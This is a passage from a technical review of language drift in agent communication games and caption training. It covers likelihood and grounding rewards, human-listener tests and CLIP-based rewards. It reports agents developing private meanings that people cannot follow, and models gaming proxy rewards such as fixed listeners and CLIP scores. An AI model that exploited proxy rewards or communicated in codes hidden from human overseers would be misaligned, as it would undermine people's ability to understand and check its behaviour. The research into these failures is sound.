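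The likelihood reward also shrank the speaker's vocabulary. On captions, the speaker used 2,867 distinct words before the game, 3,197 after training with the task reward alone, and 2,438 after training with the likelihood reward. The likelihood-trained speaker also began using many quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in photo captions. Lee and colleagues print two of its messages as examples, and both end in a string of quotation marks.

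### Better likelihood, worse translation

Lee and colleagues also tracked how probable the messages were under the Wikipedia language model during training. The speaker with only the task reward soon wrote very improbable English, so low likelihood was a sign of the worst drift. But the speaker with the likelihood reward and no grounding reached a slightly better likelihood than the one with both, even though its English BLEU was lower. Anyone choosing between those two by perplexity would have picked the one that had drifted further.

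Unsurprisingly, a speaker scores a little higher on likelihood when it doesn't also have to satisfy a grounding reward. The result matters because a developer without reference translations might have only perplexity to judge the speaker by.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reran the game with a different training algorithm. They measured the likelihood of the English messages with a caption model, and tested their meaning by having an image scorer use each message to pick the right photograph out of 20. With no guard against drift, the average negative log-likelihood (lower means more probable) rose from 2.49 to 5.33, and the scorer's accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.7%.

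Speakers that had kept their English ranked differently on the two measures. One that kept practicing on human translations during the game scored 2.59 on likelihood (lower is better) and 23.7% on photographs. Another, trained by a method called seeded iterated learning, had a better likelihood score, 2.15, but scored only 21.7% on photographs. The difference in photographs is small, but the speaker with the better likelihood score was again the one whose messages fitted the pictures less well. In both experiments, likelihood separated broken English from good English but misranked speakers whose English was passable.

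### "Punk" for "child"

The clearest case of changed meaning in Lee and colleagues' experiment is a speaker that wrote "punk" for "child". In the development set, 35 captions had "child" in their English reference, and this speaker used "punk" in 15 of them. Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the agents must have made the connection while playing.

For a caption about a child sitting on a rock formation, the speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced the correct German for "a child sits on a rock". For a caption about a toddler eating a snack at a table, the speaker wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The listener again wrote "Kind" (German for "child") and correctly mentioned a table, but described the child as reading a book.

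The book example shows that the listener was partly guessing from what captions usually contain, so single examples are weak evidence of a private code. The listener also translated "a old teaching" as "an older man". Lu and colleagues cite this as semantic drift, but "man" is a natural guess after "old" in a photo caption. "Punk" is stronger evidence because the speaker used it so regularly.

Lee and colleagues call this token flipping. They saw it in speakers trained on the task reward, less often in speakers that also had the likelihood reward, and never in speakers that had both likelihood and grounding. They give a count only for "punk" and don't say which reward that speaker had.

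The lower frequency of flips under the likelihood reward fits the two-object game, where the penalty for swapping two words grows with the difference between their probabilities. "Punk" is presumably much rarer in captions than "child", so a language model would penalize it every time. It would penalize a switch between "child" and "woman" much less. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the flips that survived were mostly between common words, so this explanation remains a guess.

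Token flipping also shows how little a change in one word affects BLEU. Lu and colleagues count 1,013 captions in the Multi30k validation set, so the 15 captions with "punk" make up about 1.5% of it. If those captions were typical and lost every match, a score of 25 would drop by only about 0.4 points, well below the standard deviation between runs with the likelihood reward. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports the same weakness in current translation metrics. When only the key word of a sentence was wrong, people rated the translation low, but the metrics scored it much higher because almost everything else was right.

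### What grounding added

Adding grounding to the likelihood reward raised English BLEU by 1.1 to 2.0 points, depending on the language model. Adding it to the task reward alone raised BLEU by 1.8 points. These gains look small next to the 9 to 13 points from the likelihood reward, and a reader who looked only at BLEU could conclude that the agents needed little more than fluency.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, grammar heavily affects BLEU, as Lee and colleagues point out when explaining why grounding did so little by itself. Second, grounding improved recall of words that matter for the meaning, from .21 to .33 for adjectives and from .18 to .26 for verbs. Recall of the small words, which the likelihood reward had already brought back, rose less.

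The size of the gain is also uncertain. With only three runs of each kind and standard deviations of up to 1.9, chance could easily produce a gap of one or two points for any one language model, though it is less likely to produce a gap in the same direction for all four. Lee and colleagues report that every difference was significant at p < 0.02, but for each type of training they tested only the run with the middle German score. The test shows that those particular speakers differed but can't show that new runs would differ in the same way.

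An image-caption scorer doesn't check everything a sentence means either. Shi, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples*, tested VSE++, the kind of scorer that Lee and colleagues used. Given a photograph and 5,000 captions, it ranked a correct caption first 55.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues then added 300 altered versions of the photograph's own captions, changing a noun, a number or a relation. For example, "A person feeding a cat with a banana" might become a person feeding a dog, or a cat feeding a person. The success rate fell to 35.6%, or to 45.7% when only the noun changes were added. A reward based on such a scorer could therefore fail to penalize some of the same swaps that a likelihood reward misses.

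Other rewards meant to capture meaning can fail too. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes training a translator only on a learned score of how well a translation preserves meaning. The score stayed high while BLEU fell quickly, because the model learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. The paper therefore combines the learned score with BLEU, much as Lee and colleagues combined grounding with likelihood.

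### Later runs of the same game

Lu and colleagues' rerun confirmed the main result. Over five seeds, training on the task reward alone lowered English BLEU from 29.39 to 14.5 while German BLEU rose from 15.68 to 27.11. The amount of drift depended on the setup, however. When they capped message length, English BLEU fell only to 23.41. Lee and colleagues' speaker had dropped to 12.38 with the same kind of cap, so the training algorithm seems to make a large difference.

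Lu and colleagues also retested the likelihood reward, using a language model trained on captions. It did better than the task reward alone on both English and German, but English still drifted more than under their own method. A KL penalty with the same language model as its reference did worse than the task reward alone on both languages. They attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards spreading probability over many messages. Lee and colleagues had also rewarded spread, but they tuned its weight separately, so the balance between that reward and the likelihood term may matter more than the presence of either.

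Longer training can also cause failures that don't appear in shorter runs. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) again saw English collapse under the task reward. Speakers that kept training on human translations preserved their English for about 150,000 steps and then lost it suddenly, in run after run. Giving the human translations more weight only delayed the collapse. Lee and colleagues stopped each run based on its German score on development data, so nobody knows whether their likelihood reward would have kept working in longer runs.

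No one has repeated the comparison of likelihood and grounding at the scale of current language models. The networks in these experiments were tiny, which may explain some of their stranger messages. Size alone doesn't remove the underlying problem, since Sullivan and Koller found that some terms had come to refer to different things in a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose the better of two English captions, sometimes showing them the French sentence as well. Without the French, people preferred the speaker from before the game to the one that had kept practicing on human translations in 69% of comparisons. With the French, they preferred it in only 40%. The sample was small and the reversal could be due to chance, but Lu and colleagues have a sensible explanation. The earlier speaker wrote grammatical sentences that were often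 poor translations, and a reader can't see that without the source. It translated a sentence about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man named after a rock man".

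## A picture game tested on human listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues used their picture game to test directly whether people could understand each speaker, by having them act on its messages. They also gave the messages to the listener that had trained with that speaker and to another listener that had learned from human captions.

### The pictures and the listeners

The pictures are about 10,000 clip-art scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, playing in a park. People assembled them from a library of 58 pieces, according to *CoDraw* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which used the same scenes for a drawing game. People also wrote about six captions for each scene, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear".

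A listener who guesses between the two scenes is right half the time. Lazaridou and colleagues built an easy set and a hard set of 1,000 pairs each. The scenes in a hard pair look more alike. The results below are for hard pairs unless otherwise noted.

Before testing any agents, the researchers had two people play the game with human captions for 50 rounds per condition. The success rate was 0.81 when the listener received a random caption of the target, and 0.97 when the human speaker could see both pictures and choose the caption. The speaker therefore has to mention something that distinguishes the two pictures, as well as use accurate English. This leaves room for training to make messages more useful to people.

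The co-trained listener learned together with the speaker and received the right answer after each round. The fixed listener was trained only beforehand, on human captions chosen by a simple rule. For each pair of pictures, the rule picked the target's caption that shared the fewest words with the other picture's captions. For the human test, the researchers collected 400 judgments per speaker and mixed messages from several speakers so that nobody could get used to one speaker's habits.

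### How each guard works

Most of the speakers start from a captioner, a network that learned to predict the words of human captions from the target picture. It doesn't use the other picture. In its "greedy" form, it always writes the most probable next word.

Fine-tuning trains this captioner by reinforcement learning on the game, with the co-trained listener picking the pictures. The speaker still receives only the target picture, so it can learn from the reward which kinds of caption tend to work, but it can't compare the target with the other picture. One version adds a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. Lazaridou and colleagues don't specify whether the reference model also received the picture, so the penalty may have been conditional or unconditional.

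Multi-task training mixes the game with more practice on human captions. At each step, the network minimizes

game loss + λ × caption loss

where the caption loss is the negative log-probability of a human caption for the picture. This is a form of grounding, because the captions belong to particular pictures. But both losses change the same network, so the game can still alter what words mean. The researchers tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

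Reranking keeps the captioner frozen and uses the game to train only a small additional model, the reranker. The captioner samples 20 captions of the target, and the reranker compares both pictures and chooses which caption to send. Training can therefore change which captions the speaker sends but not how the captioner writes.

The researchers built two kinds of reranker. In a product of experts, the probability of choosing caption s is proportional to

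f(s | both pictures) × c(s | target)^λ

where f is the learned score and c is the frozen captioner's probability. Say there are only two candidates. The captioner gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the learned score gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With λ = 0, the captioner's probabilities don't count and the speaker sends the second caption 70% of the time. With λ = 1, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so it sends the first caption 63% of the time. Setting λ to 1 therefore pushes the speaker toward captions that the captioner finds likely.

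The noisy channel replaces f with the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the caption s. The speaker computes this estimate by matching s against each picture separately, so a caption that fits both equally well gets 0.5. The estimate is learned from the game's reward, so it can also pick up private meanings.

### Success with machines and with people

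The last column of the table gives the average log-probability of a message under a language model that has no access to the picture. Values closer to zero mean more probable English.

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no English | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 | not measured |
| Greedy captioner, no training on the game | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −8.63 |
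| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −442.00 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | −11.75 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −18.08 |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −10.68 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −10.18 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −8.95 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −10.02 |

Agents that invented their own code from 100 symbols did best with each other, and people could only guess what they meant.

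The KL penalty worked well at preserving the form of messages, raising their log-probability from −442 to −11.75. It also raised success with people from 0.62 to 0.69, but people had succeeded 0.78 of the time with the captioner before it played the game. The difference of 0.09 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Training with the KL penalty slightly raised the speaker's success with its partner, from 0.77 to 0.79, but made its messages less useful to people.

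Multi-task training gave a similar result. Raising the weight on captions tenfold made the messages much more probable, but the success rate with human listeners stayed about the same (0.71 and 0.69).

Of the speakers trained on the game, only the noisy channel was significantly easier for people to understand than the greedy captioner. But it had one of the lowest success rates with its own partner among the English-writing speakers in the table, so anyone choosing a speaker by that measure would not have picked the best one.

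### More fluent, but no easier to follow

The two product-of-experts speakers differ only in how much weight they give the captioner's probabilities, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. With λ = 1, the average log-probability was 1.23 higher, which makes a typical message about 3.4 times as probable. Some of this increase could come from shorter messages, since the figures are totals for whole messages. The messages also fitted the target better according to a language model that did receive the picture (−7.94 against −8.79).

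People nevertheless succeeded 0.78 of the time with the more fluent speaker and 0.81 with the other. With 400 judgments each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.81 × 0.19/400 + 0.78 × 0.22/400) = 0.029

The difference of 0.03 is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.09. The data therefore can't show that the less fluent speaker was better, but they make it unlikely that the extra fluency improved success with human listeners by more than about 0.03.

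The greedy captioner also scored higher on likelihood than the noisy channel, although people did better with the noisy channel's captions. This is probably because a detail that separates two similar pictures is often less expected than a general description. For one picture, the noisy channel produced "jenny is wearing a funny hat", while the greedy captioner produced "mike is wearing a hat", which named the wrong child.

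The sentence that put the tent "in the tree", with "tree" standing for the ground, came from the product of experts with λ = 0. Its captioner was frozen, so training on the game had not changed which sentences it was likely to write. The reranker chose this one from the 20 samples. Lazaridou and colleagues report that this speaker occasionally shifted the meanings of words, but they don't give a count. One such sentence is weak evidence of a new meaning, because a captioner can also make mistakes, as the greedy captioner did with Mike.

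Fluency does matter to people when the text is close to gibberish. In *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023) had captioning methods describe one of ten similar photographs. One method favored words that were probable for the target and improbable for the other photographs. When the researchers set it to maximize a machine listener's success, its captions had a perplexity of about 4,094. The machine listener picked the right photograph 77.5% of the time, and people did so 54.0% of the time. With a milder setting, perplexity fell to 367 and the machine's success rate fell to 73.2%, but people's rose to 63.7%.

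Below that level, perplexity poorly predicted whether people would succeed with the captions. An ordinary captioner's captions had a perplexity of 99, lower than the 138 of human captions, yet people succeeded 48.7% of the time with the captioner's and 81.7% with the human ones.

### Choosing among true captions that people wrote

Bad grammar and wrong words could explain much of the gap between machine and human listeners, so Lazaridou and colleagues designed a test that excluded both. They replaced the captioner's samples with captions that people had written for the target picture, and the speaker, a product of experts, could only choose one of these. Every message was therefore English written by a person and, apart from any annotators' mistakes, described the target correctly.

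The researchers then trained more and more parts of the agents on the game. They started with only the speaker's reranker. Next they added the speaker's image network, which turns a picture into the features the agent uses, and finally the listener's image network.

| What the game trained | Co-trained listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
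| Reranker and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

As more components learned from the game, the agents understood each other better, but people understood the speaker less. If each human figure is again based on 400 judgments, the fall from 0.92 to 0.88 is about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline. The total change in the gap, 0.12, is about five standard errors.

Part of that change may be harmless. The image networks had learned from photographs, so training them on cartoons could have helped the co-trained listener recognize what the captions describe, which would raise its success without any private meanings. But that wouldn't explain why people did worse. The speaker had the same captions to choose from throughout, so it must have begun choosing ones that were less helpful to people.

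The caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, comes from this experiment. The co-trained listener could have chosen the right picture by luck, so the evidence for a private meaning is in the table's totals. But the example shows how such a meaning could work.

Suppose "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is sitting" are both true of both pictures. The speaker sends the first caption when the target is the brighter picture and the second when it is the darker one. The choice of caption carries one bit of information, which is enough to identify one of two pictures, so a listener that has learned this habit succeeds every time. A person who reads either caption can only guess, and succeeds half the time.

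No form-based reward could detect this habit, because both captions are ordinary human English whichever picture is the target. A conditional reference model, which checks captions against the target, wouldn't help either, because both captions are true of the target.

To detect the problem, a test has to include the other picture and a listener that knows only the ordinary meaning of the words. That listener's success rate would be 0.5.

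Kim and colleagues found that human sentences can serve as a code even without reinforcement learning. In their game, one player describes a clip-art scene piece by piece and the other tries to redraw it. They built a describing program that, for each piece in the scene, found the most similar piece in a record of human games and copied the message a person had sent about it. A drawing program compared each message it received with those in the same record, found the most similar one, and added the piece a person had drawn in response.

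Together, the two programs reproduced scenes more accurately than pairs of people did, although their messages often didn't match what the drawing program drew. Some messages mentioned objects that weren't in the scene, such as a swing. The sentences worked as a code shared by the two programs. When the drawing program received messages that people had written for new scenes, it scored 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 4.17 for two people.

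### What the gap between listeners measures

The gap between the co-trained listener's success rate and people's needs a baseline if it is to measure pragmatic drift, because people understand real English better than these listeners do. When a program sent random human captions, the listener's success rate was 0.74 and people's was 0.81, a gap of −0.07. When it sent the caption sharing the fewest words with the other picture's captions, the rates were 0.73 and 0.87, a gap of −0.14. A speaker with a gap of zero could therefore still be relying on some private meanings that offset its listener's weaker English.

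Captions can also work much better for a model than for people when the model never trained on a game with the captioner. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave captions from an ordinary captioner to a separate image-retrieval model and to people. Both had to pick the described frame from ten nearly identical video frames. The researchers selected the test cases so that the model succeeded on exactly half of them. People succeeded on only 12.8%, barely better than guessing. With human captions, people succeeded 54.3% of the time and the model 16.3%. The captioner and the retrieval model both used an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, so they may have shared patterns learned by CLIP.

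A change in the gap during training is better evidence of drift than the size of the gap at the end. The test with human captions is convincing mainly because the gap grew as the agents gained more ways to adapt.

Another way to deal with the problem is to train the partners separately. Kim and colleagues trained the describing and drawing programs on different halves of their data and then paired them, a method they call crosstalk. Two programs that haven't trained together can't rely on a code that only they share, although they could still have habits in common. With crosstalk, machine scores were close to scores with people. Their best describing program scored 3.67 with a machine partner and 3.65 with people.

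### Training with a fixed listener

A fixed listener can't learn a speaker's private meanings, so it is a useful stand-in for people. Across the eight English-writing speakers in the main table, its success rate differed from people's by an average of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the co-trained listeners.

Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained four of the speakers with the fixed listener supplying the reward.

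| Speaker | People, after training with co-trained listener | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

With people, the fine-tuned speaker gained 0.06 and the product of experts gained 0.05, each a little under two standard errors. The other two barely changed. Even with the fixed listener, the fine-tuned speaker scored below the 0.78 of the captioner it started from.

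The fixed listener also became a less accurate stand-in for people once speakers trained on its choices. It overestimated people's success with these four speakers by 0.015 on average when it only evaluated them, and by 0.065 when it also supplied the reward. This is a small example of Goodhart's law. The listener models English imperfectly, so a speaker can earn reward by finding captions that this listener interprets correctly but people don't. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) traces a similar failure to listeners that are very confident about messages unlike any they trained on, and reduces it by training with several listeners.

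Fixed listeners can still be very helpful. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner to help a frozen CLIP model find a photograph among 99 others. They then asked people to use captions to find photographs among nine similar ones. People succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's captions, 47.6% with its captions after training, and 42.8% with the captions that accompanied the photographs on the web.

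During the same training, the captioner's BLEU score against those web captions fell from 7.32 to 3.92. Its captions became less like the human text but more useful to people, largely because they used more words for visible features such as colors. The web captions were often vague, so resembling them was a poor goal.

### Limits and later tests with people

Lazaridou and colleagues found small differences in their test with human captions, and they don't report how much results varied between training runs. The cartoons contain few kinds of object, and the only task was to pick one of two pictures. Reranking also depends on a captioner that already describes the target well. The researchers expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model whose samples don't fit the situation.

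Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) also tested photographs and text in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*. In the photograph game, the speaker described one picture and the listener had to pick it out of ten. In the text game, the speaker translated an English sentence into German, and the listener had to find the English sentence. The human players were 45 students. In the photograph game, each speaker agent played 1,000 games with human listeners, and each listener agent played 400 with human speakers. The text game used 100 messages.

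Gupta and colleagues argue that BLEU can detect some loss of grammar and meaning but not pragmatic drift. They therefore compared how well each agent played with people to how well two people played together. The students didn't know who their partner was and never played the same agent twice in a row, which kept them from learning private conventions such as calling cats "onions".

In both games, the agents that came closest to human pairs had trained with a growing collection of earlier partners. They also had the highest BLEU scores in the main comparisons, so these results don't include a case where a speaker that people found harder to follow had a higher BLEU score.

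This comparison with human pairs doesn't separate drift from ordinary lack of skill. One of the speakers described a bear as "a black dog", probably because it misidentified the animal. The researchers also excluded human messages that gave inconsistent results across listeners or differed too much from the reference captions, which may have made human pairs look better than they would in ordinary play.

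In more recent work, machine listeners remain an unreliable guide to human understanding. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained speakers to point out objects in pictures and found that one speaker rewarded by a machine listener did well with another machine but less well with people. Rewards based on estimates of where a human listener would look improved success with people by up to 4.8 percentage points.

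Private conventions need not be a problem for people if they can learn them too. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to prefer the shortest description that still led a listener to the right picture. The listener was a separate model trained on human captions. In tests, people saw the same four photographs repeatedly and were told the right answer after each guess. Over a game, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. These conventions formed during the conversation, where the person could follow them, whereas the co-trained agents in the cartoon game had formed theirs during training, before any person saw a message.

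## Image captions rewarded by a grammar classifier

A discriminator can be a stricter check than a language model because it learns from bad text as well as good. Image-captioning researchers have used one to fix ungrammatical captions, and their results show which faults it can and can't detect.

### The ideal discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the best possible discriminator. Suppose it receives equal numbers of human and agent messages and estimates the probability D(m) that message m is human. Training maximizes the log-probability it gives to the right answer, which for a single message comes to

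p_human(m) log D(m) + p_agent(m) log(1 − D(m))

where p_human and p_agent are the message's frequencies in the two sets. Setting the derivative with respect to D(m) to zero gives

D(m) = p_human(m) / (p_human(m) + p_agent(m))

A message that people write four times as often as the agent does scores 0.8. If the agent's frequencies match people's exactly, every message scores 0.5.

When the discriminator also takes the image x as input, the same derivation applies to each image separately:

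D(m, x) = p_human(m|x) / (p_human(m|x) + p_agent(m|x))

Suppose half the photographs show a dog chasing a cat and half show a cat chasing a dog. People describe them correctly 98% of the time and swap the animals the other 2%, while a captioner always swaps them. The captioner's captions score 0.5 with the text-only discriminator, as in the two-object game. If the discriminator also receives the image, they score 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02.

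The derivation assumes a discriminator that can represent any function and that keeps retraining as the agent changes. Developers may instead train a classifier once, on negative examples that didn't come from the agent, and then freeze it. The formula then holds if p_agent is replaced with the message's frequency among those negative examples. It gives no value for a message that appears in neither the positive nor the negative examples, so the classifier's score there depends on how it generalizes.

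Freezing the classifier also removes a check on repetitive output. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) studied captioners trained to maximize CIDEr, a word-overlap score like BLEU that compares a caption with several human ones. One captioner gave four different photographs the same sentence. If a captioner wrote a sentence four times as often as people do, a discriminator that kept retraining would lower the sentence's score to 0.2, while a frozen classifier would leave it unchanged.

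### A captioner that began to repeat words

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, wanted captions with more detail than people usually provide. They trained a captioner to predict human captions of photographs, then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward came from CLIP, which has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text:

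CLIP-S = 2.5 × max(cosine of the angle between the two vectors, 0)

The CLIP reward depends on the picture, so it isn't form-based, but the captions became ungrammatical and began to repeat words. One caption of planes at an airport ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match text with images, which didn't require it to tell good grammar from bad.

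The researchers responded with a grammar head, a small classifier that takes CLIP's text vector and estimates the probability g(c) that caption c is grammatical. Its positive examples were human captions. For the negative examples, they took human captions and randomly repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled their tokens. They trained CLIP's text network together with the grammar head, then used the reward

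R = 2 × CLIP-S + g(c)

The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

| Training after imitation of human captions | CIDEr | Photograph found from caption | Recall of relation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.3 | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 20.9% | 22.4% |
| CLIP-S reward | 11.2 | 42.5% | 24.9% |
| CLIP-S and grammar reward | 71.0 | 35.8% | 27.5% |

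The grammar reward restored most of the lost resemblance to human captions. The remaining gap may not be a fault, since the captions often mentioned details that the human ones left out. The second column gives the percentage of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the right photograph first. Human captions scored 29.5%, but the comparison favors the captioners trained on a CLIP reward.

The last column shows how many words the caption contained from phrases people wrote to describe how the objects in each photograph were related. The count ignores word order, so a caption that swapped the dog and the cat would get the same score.

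Cho and colleagues also asked people to compare captions of 50 photographs, with ten people judging each criterion. Overall, people preferred the full reward's captions in 49.0% of comparisons and those of the captioner that had only imitated people in 41.8%. With about 500 judgments, that difference is roughly 1.7 standard errors, which is weaker than the strong preference the researchers describe. The full reward had a clearer advantage on attributes such as color (57.2% to 36.8%), but the two were nearly tied on relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%), the criterion on which swapped roles should matter most. The full reward did better on relations against the captioner trained on CIDEr (49.2% to 39.6%).

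Nobody judged captions from a model trained with the CLIP-S reward alone, so the human results don't show what the grammar head contributed. The automatic scores don't fully isolate its contribution either, because training the head also changed CLIP's text encoder.

### Negative examples determine what a classifier learns

Random corruption mostly produces broken English. Of the ten ways to swap two words in "the dog chases the cat", eight give an ungrammatical string like "the chases dog the cat", one exchanges the two copies of "the" and changes nothing, and one gives another grammatical sentence, "the cat chases the dog".

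A text-only classifier can't learn who chased whom even from that last case, because the same sentence correctly describes other photographs. Suppose the human captions include 80 copies of "the dog chases the cat" and 20 of the reverse, and each yields one negative example by swapping two of its words at random. On average, ten negatives will read "the dog chases the cat" (eight unchanged and two reversed), and ten will read "the cat chases the dog". The ideal classifier scores the first sentence 80/90, or 0.89, and the second 20/30, or 0.67, so it scores the more common caption higher whatever the photograph shows.

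*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) used a different source of negatives. Its method, Self-Cap, takes them from two captioners whose captions had become faulty under CLIP-based rewards. One had trained on CLIP-S and the other on PAC-S, a similar score from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner data. Another copy of CLIP was fine-tuned to score each photograph's human caption above the two faulty ones and above the captions of other photographs. This copy's similarity score was then the reward for a new captioner, with no separate grammar term.

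They also tried negatives made by hand by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing random words. The table compares captioners trained with each kind of negative. SPICE measures how well a caption's objects, attributes and relations match those in human captions.

| Negative examples | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made corruptions | 41.2 | 22.3 |
| Captions from the CLIP-S captioner | 57.3 | 22.3 |
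| Captions from the PAC-S captioner | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| Captions from both captioners | 81.4 | 21.9 |
| Captions from both captioners and hand-made corruptions | 60.4 | 21.7 |

Real errors worked much better than invented ones, and adding invented errors to the real ones made the results worse. Captions also averaged fewer repeated words, with 2.6 under Self-Cap compared with 11.2 under CLIP-S. But SPICE hardly changed, so the improvement was mostly in wording. Self-Cap's reward model takes the photograph as input, so it could in principle learn to reject false captions. But when the faulty captions are full of repeated words, it can reject them without using the photograph.

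Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, provide more direct evidence that the choice of negatives matters for meaning. They compared a short, correct description of a photograph, such as "a dog", with the same description plus one plausible but false detail, such as "a dog on a skateboard". CLIP scored the correct description higher only 34.0% of the time, and 27.8% when the false detail was a relation, compared with 50% for guessing. A captioner rewarded by CLIP-S could therefore often raise its reward by adding plausible details that aren't in the picture.

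The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP with different false captions as negatives. When the negatives changed only objects or their attributes, the model passed 71.7% of the tests with a false object or attribute but only 36.5% of those with a false relation. When some negatives also contained false relations, it passed 82.7% of the relation tests and 66.5% of the object and attribute tests.

### Whether CLIP can tell who is chasing whom

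A text-only grammar head can't check roles against the picture, so Cho and colleagues' reward depends on CLIP-S to do this. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability with 23,937 images. For each image, a model chose between a true caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the same caption with the two nouns swapped. CLIP chose correctly 61% of the time when the relation was a verb and 56% when it was spatial, such as "behind", compared with 50% for guessing.

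Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the way such models are trained. In training, CLIP must match a batch of images to their captions. A batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in different roles, so CLIP can usually find the right match just by knowing which things are present. As evidence, the researchers scrambled the words of the captions in standard image-search tests and found that most models did only slightly worse.

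They also fine-tuned CLIP with negatives made by swapping nouns or other parts of a caption. Accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%. Some of that gain may have come from learning which sentences are plausible, because a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) tested for this shortcut in a scorer trained with similar negatives. The scorer chose the true caption 85.75% of the time on the same family of tests. When the researchers replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, it still chose the original caption 48.75% of the time. Guessing would score lower, because some of the tests offered five captions rather than two.

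*Winoground*, a test by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), removes this shortcut. Each case has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, and each caption is right for one of the images. A model that always chose the more plausible caption would be wrong about one image in every case. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports that a large version of CLIP chose the right caption for both images in 28.7% of cases, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It chose the right image for both captions in only 11.0%, well below chance. This can happen when the two captions have almost the same vector, because the image that scores higher with one then scores higher with the other too. Some cases also require common sense or show unusual scenes, so the test doesn't measure only role understanding.

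Fine-tuning helps, but large errors remain. Peleg and colleagues used another test, in which a model must score two correct captions above one with its objects swapped. Their training raised one CLIP-type model's accuracy from 41.2% to 60.4%, compared with 33% for guessing. Kargi and colleagues grouped together tests of who does what to whom, such as "dog chasing cat" versus "cat chasing dog". Their best model averaged 40.1% on these tests, compared with CLIP's 34.6%. Because the tests have different chance levels, these averages are useful only for comparing the models.

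*BindCLIP* (2026) explains why matching each word to the part of the image it fits best is unlikely to fix the problem. Whether the caption says that the dog chases the cat or that the cat chases the dog, "dog" matches the dog and "cat" matches the cat, so the method measures which things are present but not which one is chasing. CLIP's vectors do keep some information about roles. In *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026), CLIP failed to match "People fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people" to the right pictures, but removing the content the two captions shared left enough difference to match them correctly. The same correction wasn't enough in another example, about a dog and a person in different places.

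### Exchanged roles under the full reward

Here is how Cho and colleagues' reward might treat four captions of a photograph in which a dog chases a cat. The cosines and grammar scores are invented, and the example assumes that human captions describe dogs chasing cats as often as cats chasing dogs.

| Caption | Cosine | 2 × CLIP-S | g | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog chases the cat | 0.300 | 1.500 | 0.95 | 2.450 |
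| the cat chases the dog | 0.298 | 1.490 | 0.95 | 2.440 |
| the horse chases the cat | 0.240 | 1.200 | 0.95 | 2.150 |
| the dog chases the cat cat | 0.305 | 1.525 | 0.20 | 1.725 |

CLIP-S penalizes the wrong animal and the grammar head penalizes the repeated word, but swapping the roles lowers the reward by only 0.01. The size of each update depends on the difference between the reward for a caption and the reward for the captioner's most probable wording. Training would therefore discourage the repeated word about 70 times as strongly as the swapped roles.

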